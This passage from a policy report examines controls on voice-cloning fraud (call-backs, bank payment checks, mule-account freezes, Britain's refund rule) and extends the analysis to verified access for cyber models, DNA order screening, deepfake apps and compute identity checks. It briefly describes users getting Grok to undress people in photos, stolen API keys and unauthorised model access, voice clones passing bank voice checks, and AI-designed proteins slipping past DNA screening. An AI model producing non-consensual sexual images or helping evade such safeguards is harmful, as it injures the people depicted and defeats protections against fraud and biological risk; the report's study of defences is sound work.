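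The victim has to choose how to check the request. Fideuram's chairman got a second confirmation, but it came from the fake lawyer, who called him. A call to Intesa's switchboard might well have saved the bank €95 million.

Companies can also require two people to approve a large or unusual payment. This fails if the second person takes the first one's word. Fideuram's finance department sent the money on the chairman's instructions, so he didn't act alone, but it isn't clear from public accounts whether anyone there made an independent check. The handwritten script in the American executive impersonation case had lines meant to stop employees from talking to colleagues, so that group evidently saw a second opinion as a threat.

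Families can agree on a code word that a relative must give before anyone sends money. It costs nothing and works against a human mimic as well as a voice clone. But a frightened parent has to remember to ask for it, and the caller can claim that the relative is too badly hurt to answer. No public trial appears to have measured how often code words or call-backs work under such pressure.

### What the bank can check

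British banks compare the payee name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. This service, Confirmation of Payee, covers more than 99% of UK payments, according to FF News. It helps when a fraudster poses as a known law firm, because the firm's name won't match the name on the mule's account. It helps much less when a fraudster imitates a woman's daughter and asks her to pay a stranger who is supposedly helping the daughter, because the fraudster can give the mule's real name.

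Banks also look for payments that are unusual for the customer, such as a large transfer to a new recipient. They can then show a warning, phone the customer, or hold the payment. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. Delay should work particularly well against fake emergencies, because victims discover the lie as soon as they reach the relative, whereas a romance fraud victim may believe the scammer for months. Payment limits reduce the loss in the meantime, but they suit households better than companies that regularly send millions.

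Some victims resist help. Benda says offenders coach customers to lie about a payment and distrust the bank's staff. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect fraud call the police. Staff made 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and prevented losses of £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). However, only 6% of the money lost to authorised payment fraud that year left through a branch, compared with 52% through mobile banking, where no clerk can notice a frightened customer. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who refuses to accept that they are being scammed.

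### When the bank relies on a voice

Some banks authenticate phone customers by voice. Like PatientDesk AI's consent check, the software accepts a voice that is similar enough to a stored sample, and engineers set the similarity threshold to reject other people's voices. Cloning models are built to reproduce the features that the software compares, so a threshold that stops human impostors may not stop a clone.

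Hong and colleagues set their voice check to accept only one human impostor in 10,000. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open systems, using 20 minutes of speech per person. Between 43% and 83% of the cloned speech passed, depending on the system. The researchers also tested a synthetic speech detector as an extra defence. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on fakes from the systems used to train it, but about 25% on speech from eight newer ones. The voice check was a research model, and a real bank would often have other information, such as the caller's phone number.

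British loss figures show no sign of a wave of such attacks. Telephone banking fraud, in which an offender gets into the account without the customer's permission, fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million. UK Finance still calls voice biometrics effective, but notes that fewer people now bank by phone. Offenders may also find it easier to deceive customers than to deceive the bank, since authorised payment fraud cost £576 million that year.

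Hong and colleagues recommend multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one kind of proof. For example, a bank could ask the customer to approve a request with a PIN in the app on their registered phone. This would also suit a patient who can no longer speak. But a caller posing as the bank can persuade the customer to approve the request, so the customer still needs to know when to refuse.

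### Mule accounts and frozen money

Some mules knowingly rent out their accounts, while others are victims themselves. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes an older home buyer in Missouri who wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account in March 2025. The FBI's recovery team asked the receiving bank to freeze the account. Its owner was the victim of another scam, and the scammers had told the owner to send $1 million to Hong Kong.

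A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the money. Both frauds used email, but a fraudster could also have used a cloned voice to persuade a victim to send money to that account. Promptly reporting one fraud can therefore protect the victim of another that uses the same account, even if the method of deception is different.

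UK Finance reports that British banks disrupted 12,438 money mules in 2025. It is unclear from this figure how many mules the banks missed, and offenders can recruit more. Stolen money is harder to recover once it becomes cryptocurrency, although investigators can sometimes trace it. In *Remarks in Cryptocurrency Investment Fraud Forfeiture Announcement*, Galeotti described an American claim to more than $225 million in cryptocurrency taken from over 400 suspected victims. That is about 4% of the $5.8 billion that he says people lost to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2024. A court has to approve such a claim before victims can get any money back.

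#### Why the FBI's success rate is so high

The FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025, in which offenders tried to steal $1.164 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. Fideuram recovered a similar share, €59 million of €95 million.

Most victims are much less likely to get their money back. The frozen money equals only about 3% of the losses reported to the FBI that year. The team can act only after someone reports the fraud. *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, published by IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, says staff contact the receiving bank only if a case meets certain criteria. The average incident the team handled involved about $298,000, while the average reported loss was about $20,700. If a victim paid with gift cards, there is no receiving account for a bank to freeze.

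For people aged 60 and over, the team froze $32.9 million of $65.4 million, or half. But that age group reported losses of $7.7 billion, according to PPC Land, so the frozen money was 0.4% of that.

Early reporting still helps victims recover their money. In August 2025, home buyers wired $449,000 after receiving an email from someone posing as their lawyers. They told their bank, and their real lawyers tried unsuccessfully to reach the receiving bank. When the FBI's team intervened, the full amount was still in the account.

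#### Warning victims who are still paying

In Operation Level Up, FBI agents call people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud. The FBI estimates that it saved $226 million in 2025 by notifying 3,780 victims, most of whom hadn't known they were being scammed. Agents also referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention.

The FBI doesn't appear to have published a formula for the savings. Its examples rely on what victims said they were going to do next. Texas Border Business reproduces the FBI's account of one man who planned to invest another $1 million and a woman who planned to sell her home to invest $500,000. Counting these sums in full assumes that the home would have sold and that no relative or bank would have stepped in, though some victims would have sent more than they had planned.

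The estimate for 2025 averages about $60,000 per victim. The average was similar for the operation's first 18 months, when agents notified 6,475 people and saved them nearly $401 million, according to Orrick (2025). A steady average doesn't show that the estimation method is accurate, but the FBI could test it by comparing how much victims sent in the weeks after a call with how much similar victims sent while agents were still trying to reach them.

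### Britain's compulsory refunds

Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most consumers who fall for authorised payment fraud:

- The sending and receiving firms each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim.
- The customer should normally get the money within five business days, minus an optional deduction of up to £100.
- A firm can refuse a customer who took too little care, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves.
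- The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, but only for payments between UK accounts. It excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

Many large banks already refunded customers under a voluntary code. The biggest change was for the receiving firm, which had generally paid nothing even when it had provided the mule's account.

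The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rule, commissioned an independent review. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) used data from firms that handle about 95% of payments on Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers. It compared the last nine months of 2023 with the rule's first year:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
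| Fraudulent payments per month | About 40,000 | About 35,000 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Losses on international payments, which the rule excludes | £21 million in 2023 | £60 million in 2025 |
| Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59 million in 2023 | £153 million in 2025 |

After adjusting for the time of year, Frontier Economics found that the value of fraud on Faster Payments had fallen by 21%, or £73 million a year. UK Finance's total for authorised payment fraud rose from £460 million in 2023 to £576 million in 2025, but that total counts cases when banks close them, whereas Frontier Economics counts payments when victims make them. Victims may take an average of 18 months to report investment fraud, so many of the cases in the 2025 total probably began before the rule.

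To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier Economics included only fraud that victims reported within six months. The 21% figure is therefore weak evidence about slow investment frauds, and investment fraud is the most costly type.

#### Whether the rule caused the fall

The rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so Frontier Economics relies partly on differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Some of that pattern could be due to chance, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one.

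Interviews provide better support. Firms that hadn't belonged to the voluntary code, and so faced the largest new costs, were more likely to describe major changes. One called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls.

Some of the fraud may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international payments rose by £39 million. If the rule caused the whole increase, displacement offset about half of the £73 million reduction. Growth in payments to cryptocurrency exchanges began before the rule, and most of those losses are already in the Faster Payments figures. Which? (2026) also points to a sharp rise in fraudulent transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule also doesn't cover.

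The new controls and paperwork cost firms £44 million to £56 million a year, so Frontier Economics puts the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole rise in international fraud, and a likely fall in fraud that victims hadn't yet reported is also counted, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Neither range includes the cost of delaying legitimate payments, which the PSR had estimated at £6 million to £25 million a year. But fraud might well have grown without the rule, in which case the true benefit is larger.

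Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims, and banks refunded most of the rest with their own money. The 16% figure is a better guide to an ordinary victim's chances of recovery than the FBI's 58%, because it covers all eligible claims.

Firms refunded 88% of eligible losses, or £316 million, over the first 18 months (PSR, 2026). The 65% in the table is lower because it also counts fraud that firms judged ineligible. The PSR plans to hold a formal consultation on the rules in December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

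### Who pays when a platform or phone company fails

British banks pay even if a fraudulent advert or a spoofed call caused the loss. Victims' reports trace 66% of authorised payment fraud cases to online sources and 17% to calls and texts, and UK Finance wants technology and phone companies to contribute. Other governments have divided the bill differently:

| | Refund for the victim | If a platform failed | If a phone company failed |
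|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Usually, up to £85,000 | Banks still pay | Banks still pay |
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, from December 2024 | Only for certain phishing losses that the customer didn't authorise | Platforms are outside the framework | It pays if it broke its duties and the bank did not |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025 | Not automatic; depends on a company having broken its duties | It may owe compensation | It may owe compensation |
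| EU payment services reform, agreed by negotiators in November 2025 | Yes, if the fraudster posed as the customer's bank | It repays the bank if it knew of fraudulent content and left it online | The announced deal included no equivalent liability |

Under these rules, a mother who sends money to a caller posing as her daughter would fare very differently from country to country. In the UK, she would probably get a refund if the money went to another British account. Singapore's framework wouldn't cover her, because she authorised the payment. The EU's refund for impersonation wouldn't cover her either, because the caller didn't pose as her bank. In Australia, she would have to show that a bank, platform or phone company had broken its duties.

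The British system is the simplest for victims and gives banks the strongest incentive to prevent fraud, but it gives platforms no financial reason to remove fraudulent adverts. Australia's system can apply to every company involved, but it leads to arguments about which one failed. American law generally protects customers against transfers they didn't authorise, but not against those a fraudster tricked them into making.

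### Delays, careless customers and other ways to pay

As with scam call detectors, even an accurate payment check stops more legitimate money than fraudulent money. After the British rule took effect, £116 of every £1 million sent was fraudulent. If a new check caught half of that and wrongly held 0.1% of legitimate money, it would hold £58 of fraud and about £1,000 of legitimate payments per £1 million sent. A short delay may be acceptable for most transfers, but it could make someone lose a house purchase. Frontier Economics found that firms had mainly added checks to riskier payments, and that the use of Faster Payments kept growing.

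Another worry is that people will take less care if they expect a refund, though there is little sign of this so far. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care, and another 0.5% by value because the customer had invented the fraud. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so most were unlikely to be relying on it. Rejections are an imperfect measure of carelessness, though, because firms told Frontier Economics that they found it hard to reject claims from careless customers. Behaviour could also change as more people learn about refunds.

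Offenders can avoid bank transfers by sending a courier for cash, asking for gift cards, or directing victims to cryptocurrency kiosks, which turn cash into cryptocurrency. Americans reported losing $389 million through these kiosks in 2025, 58% more than the year before, PPC Land reports. The victim's bank may still see a large cash withdrawal, and a clerk can ask about it, but no receiving bank can freeze the money afterwards.

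### The effect on voice cloning fraud

None of the recovery or refund figures separates cases that involved a cloned voice. The nearest evidence is UK Finance's breakdown by type of fraud:

| Losses | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | £78.9 million | £67.9 million | £55.5 million |
| Impersonation of other organisations | £57.3 million | £37.2 million | £36.9 million |
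| Impersonation of a chief executive or other senior manager | £11.6 million | £11.9 million | £5.6 million |
| Investment fraud | £107.8 million | £158.1 million | £221.5 million |

Losses from impersonation fraud therefore fell in Britain while voice cloning became cheaper and better. UK Finance attributes the fall to investment in prevention and public education. The refund rule is unlikely to explain the whole fall in executive impersonation, since many victims are companies too large to qualify. Those companies may still have benefited from stricter checks on mule accounts.

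The figures can't show that cloning is rare, because cloned voices could account for a growing share of a shrinking total. They also have no separate category for scammers posing as relatives, and cloned celebrities may have contributed to the rise in investment fraud.

American banks report the opposite trend. Benda cites a survey of 14 large banks in which the average number of identified bank impersonation scams rose 150% between 2024 and 2025. The comparison is loose, because the British figures measure money lost, while the American banks may have counted attempts or got better at spotting scams.

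The British refund rule might help victims of voice cloning less than fraud victims in general. Del Mastro's $5,400 went to Mexico, and Fideuram is a large company that sent its money mainly to China and Hong Kong, so neither would have qualified. Banks could find out how typical such cases are by asking every claimant whether they heard a voice they recognised and recording where the money went.

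## Applying the findings to other dual-use model capabilities

Many AI models have dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A policymaker who wants to know whether a control from the voice cloning chain would work on another capability can ask five questions:

1. How many suppliers would have to act? The count should include foreign and careless ones, since offenders can all go to the weakest supplier.
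2. How good is the best free substitute? Testers can try the same task with the restricted model and the best downloadable one. The difference is all that a restriction takes away from offenders.
3. Can the supplier see the misuse? Staff can try to sort a mixed sample of harmful and legitimate requests.
4. Is there a later step that the offender can't avoid? Completed cases are the best guide, as the bank transfer was for fraud.
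5. How much harm does one success do?

These are rough answers for voice cloning fraud and three other kinds of misuse:

| | Voice cloning fraud | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Many | A few leading developers, plus developers of open weights | Many design tools, dozens of DNA makers | About 200 dedicated apps, plus general image models |
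| Free substitutes | Good | Some months behind | Good for design, not for making DNA | Good |
| Misuse visible to supplier | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes, in the DNA order | Nearly always, for a dedicated app |
| Later bottleneck | The payment | None that every attack shares | DNA synthesis and laboratory work | Websites that host the images |
| Harm from one success | Usually thousands of dollars | From a nuisance to a hospital shutdown | Possibly a pandemic | Lasting harm to one person |

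### Verified access to cyber models

A model that can find software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by checking the customer as well as the request.

Their rules in late 2026 appear in OpenAI's overview of its programme, Daybreak, and in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

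| Level | Who can apply | Main proof | Work it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an identity check and a hardware security key | Defence, such as reviewing code and analysing malware |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stricter verification | Authorised attacks that test a system, using specialised models |
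| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, business details for organisations, and a description of the work | Defence |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional security work, and staff background checks | Authorised attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Permission to test critical systems, and a review involving the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems and the like |

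The higher levels require much more than a passport. A security testing firm can show Anthropic an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. An offender would find these credentials harder to rent than an identity, because independent bodies keep many of the records. Cloning services couldn't easily adopt this check, because customers such as podcasters have no accrediting body and most customers want a voice within minutes.

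*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models carried out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Someone who got Blue access with a rented identity would therefore gain little for this kind of work. The test measures willingness more than skill, and OpenAI had trained the Cyber model to refuse less.

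Restrictions on dual-use capabilities also hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Individuals can't apply for the top access levels at OpenAI or Anthropic, however skilled they are. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but Red Team reviews have been taking longer because of demand.

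#### What the programmes have achieved

There is good evidence that the restricted models find software flaws. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them new. OpenAI at first gave the model only to selected Red customers.

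Repairing software flaws has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defence. It also uses Claude models to search open-source software. By 2 November, these searches had produced 37,966 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's public dashboard. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of patches for 629, or 12%.

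Critics have questioned these figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, although its dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but he used Anthropic's own records. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic had released too few details. Anthropic agrees that checking and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

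There is less evidence about prevented attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving Mythos-class models or Fable, their more restricted public counterpart, was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. We would expect this pattern if the restrictions worked, but the report includes only notable cases that Anthropic caught, and far fewer people had access to Mythos. Attackers also did a lot with the other models. One Russian espionage group used them to target more than 20 organisations, so it may not have needed anything better.

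Outsiders can also gain access without passing a check. A few members of a private online forum accessed Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They reportedly didn't use it for hacking. In another case, criminals stole a company's key to Anthropic's API and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Checking the company's identity would not have prevented this, because the company was genuine. Anthropic now requires verified customers to replace such keys at least weekly, and will stop accepting them for Defense Access on 15 December 2026.

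### How many months a restriction buys

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that the gap is somewhat longer for attacks with many steps.

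Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks that involved taking control of V8, a component of the Chrome browser, while the strongest closed models succeeded in 20 on average. The agencies had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 much more reliable on long tasks than earlier open models, and suggested that the gap might be shrinking.

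OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the time before such abilities spread a "defender's window". Glasswing began on 7 April, so an open model four to seven months behind would match Mythos Preview between August and November. Anthropic's patching figures show how little defenders may get done in that time. By early November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. Many of the reports were probably recent, and the dashboard doesn't include the fixes that Glasswing's partners were making to their own software. Still, most of the reported flaws would have been open to attack when the window closed.

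The gap depends partly on the choices of open-model developers. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training to avoid publishing weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The model kept its general coding skills, and someone with enough data and computing power might add the missing cyber skills through further training. That month, China also proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or search for vulnerabilities.

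A model can be useful to an attacker without being the best available. *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5. DeepSeek's open models are popular with these groups, although TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model they had used.

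The more important question is therefore when free models become good enough for the harmful task. Voice cloning passed that point some time ago. In cybersecurity the point keeps moving. If defenders use each new restricted model to fix the flaws it can find, a model six months behind will find fewer of them, and the next restriction can be as useful as the last. Defenders can't fix the human body's vulnerability to viruses in the same way. Once a free model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, restricting other models would do little to keep that help from him.

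### Screening DNA orders

Biological design tools propose proteins or genetic sequences, many of them for medicines. To use a sequence, a person needs physical DNA, and most laboratories order it from a manufacturer. A manufacturer that screens its orders does roughly the following:

1. Software compares the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins.
2. Staff check who the customer is and whether the customer has a plausible use for it.
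3. If the sequence matches, they ask for an explanation, and refuse the order or contact the authorities if the answer doesn't satisfy them.

This works regardless of which model designed the sequence, just as a bank can hold a payment regardless of which tool cloned the voice. The manufacturer also has more information than a bank, because it sees the sequence itself.

AI can weaken the first step by designing a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open-source software to design variants of 72 dangerous proteins and submitted them to screening programs. The programs missed many variants at first. Updated versions caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows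 how many would have been harmful.

DNA manufacturers' practices may be a bigger problem than the software. Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that it ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies and that 36 sent them. Like the audits of cloning services, this test doesn't measure how many offenders have tried to buy such material. An offender who obtained the DNA would still need considerable laboratory skill.

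In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from manufacturers that screen orders. This gave manufacturers a commercial reason to screen, much as a card network's rule could for voice cloning services, but privately funded buyers could still buy from manufacturers that didn't. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening that December.

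Small machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory could eventually weaken the bottleneck, as open-weight models weakened the one at voice cloning services. Governments can control these machines more easily than model weights because they are physical products that can't be copied by download. Regulators can require manufacturers to build in screening and record who buys each machine.

### Closing apps that make sexual deepfakes

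The findings on voice cloning fraud don't transfer well to sexual deepfakes, which cause harm even when they fool no one. Ding and Suresh point out that many tools already label their images as fake, yet the people depicted still suffer distress, damaged reputations and further abuse. A watermark that might protect a bank customer from voice cloning fraud therefore does almost nothing for these victims.

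The researchers describe nearly 200 programs, built on open models, that turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude one. Word filters can't stop them because the user supplies only a photograph. But the apps' purpose is obvious, whereas a voice cloning service has to guess what a customer intends. An app made to undress people without their consent has hardly any legitimate users, so in Anderljung and Hazell's terms there is almost no tradeoff between misuse and use. Governments can ban these apps, and app stores can remove them, without harming anyone like the patient who needs a copy of her own voice.

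Ding and Suresh warn that new tools appear as quickly as others close. Websites that collect the images may be harder to replace because they depend on a large audience. The biggest, MrDeepFakes, had over a billion views between 2016 and 2023. It closed in May 2025 after a company it relied on withdrew its service. People still had the software they had already downloaded, and there appears to be no good measurement of how many users moved to other sites.

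Restrictions by mainstream companies matter too, even though free tools exist. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, before its developer, xAI, tightened the restrictions. Many of those users would probably never have looked for a specialist app. Restricting the easiest tool can therefore prevent a lot of impulsive misuse, even when good substitutes are available.

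Since May 2026, American law has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. But the victim has to find the image, report it, and perhaps do both again when someone reposts it, as Ding and Suresh observe of takedown measures in general.

### Identity checks at computing providers

Governments could check who rents the computers to train a model instead of who uses it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies verify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, keep records and report risky cases to the government. Only a few companies can supply that much, and they can see how much a customer uses without reading the customer's data. The scheme would also close a loophole in American export controls, which stopped some foreign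 companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a related rule that would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The first requirement came from a 2021 order on cyberattacks, and the second from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) nevertheless treats the proposal as a precedent, and suggests that only verified customers with approved projects should get enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

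Such a scheme would miss voice cloning completely. Training a model like Alania-2 takes so little computing power that a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover huge numbers of students and small companies. Specialised biological models can also be fairly small. The scheme fits leading cyber models best, because training them takes enormous resources.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for giving cyber defenders better access than attackers, and expects future schemes to need the help of companies that run models for others. Unless it covered those companies, such a scheme would do nothing about weights that are already public. Covering them is more promising against cyberattacks than against voice cloning. Few people own the hardware to run a model with trillions of parameters, so many attackers would have to rent it, steal access to it or settle for a smaller model, whereas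 a fraudster can clone a voice on a laptop.

### Where the comparison with fraud fails

Fraud is frequent and countable, and banks can sometimes reverse it. Suppose offenders commit 10,000 voice cloning frauds a month and a new check prevents 4% of them. That is 400 fewer cases a month, about four times the variation expected from chance alone. If nothing else changed, investigators with good records could see the effect within a month or two, and the company could then tighten the check or drop it.

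Now suppose an engineered pandemic has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do $1 trillion of damage, and that a restriction also reduces this risk by 4%, to 0.96%. The restriction would save an average of $400 million a year, so a percentage reduction that looks feeble for a cloning check could justify a good deal of inconvenience to researchers here. But a century would typically pass before the first pandemic, so nobody could tell from the number of pandemics whether the restriction had worked.

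A weakness of this argument is that the 1% is invented. If the true risk is one in a million, the restriction saves $40,000 a year and probably isn't worth administering. Advocates can justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough disaster, and no number of years without one will prove them wrong.

Governments can still learn from tests. Esvelt's group didn't need an attack to discover that manufacturers would fill its orders, and AISI can measure what a model does before anyone misuses it. These tests can't measure displacement, though, and there are too few real offenders to observe it directly.

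False alarms are also easier to tolerate when screening DNA orders than when screening phone calls. Almost everyone whose order matches a dangerous sequence is an honest scientist, but a manufacturer may be able to telephone them all because it has far fewer orders than a phone company has calls. The effort is also easier to justify, since each check might prevent something far worse than fraud.

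Cyberattacks fall between fraud and pandemics in frequency. Criminals steal data often enough for companies to learn which defences work, but an attack that shut down a national power grid would be rare. Anthropic's levels partly reflect this difference, with the strictest review for people who test systems like power grids.

### Access controls or a more resilient society

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restrictions on models become less practical as the cost of building a given capability falls and more people can build it. Society must then adapt to a capability it can't keep away from offenders. The paper divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For voice cloning, a criminal penalty might deter someone from attempting a fraud (avoidance), a call back to the real relative can stop an attempt from succeeding (defence),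 and a refund reduces the damage afterwards (remedy).

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also favour resilience, as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to improve rapidly, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Anthropic's experience with software flaws supports that view. Its models found tens of thousands of possible flaws in a year, but the people who had to check and repair them remained the bottleneck, so a better model would add to the backlog.

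Supporters of access controls can draw the opposite lesson from the same delay. If repairs take a year, defenders need a year in which attackers don't have the tool, and only a restriction can provide it. Restrictions also leave more options open, because a company can widen access to a model later, as OpenAI did several times in 2026, but can't recall published weights. Defenses against biological weapons, such as vaccines, protective equipment and better ventilation, are expensive and take years to build up. Even a restriction that deters only unskilled offenders could be valuable if one of them might otherwise have killed thousands of people.

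Access controls also determine who gets protected first. The organisations that passed OpenAI's and Anthropic's checks in 2026 tended to be large or well connected, whereas a rural hospital may have no security staff to fill in the application. Foreign governments may dislike depending on an American company, especially when the US government helps review the most sensitive applications. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* responds to the first problem by offering essential services $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, though much of that is OpenAI's own products.

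A company can also share what a model produces without sharing the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run the restricted model in the background and give the customer only a security alert or a suggested patch, so the customer can't ask for an attack. A dubbing company could similarly deliver a finished film in an actor's cloned voice without giving the producers a tool that can speak any text they type. This wouldn't work for a patient's speech device, which has to say whatever the patient wants.
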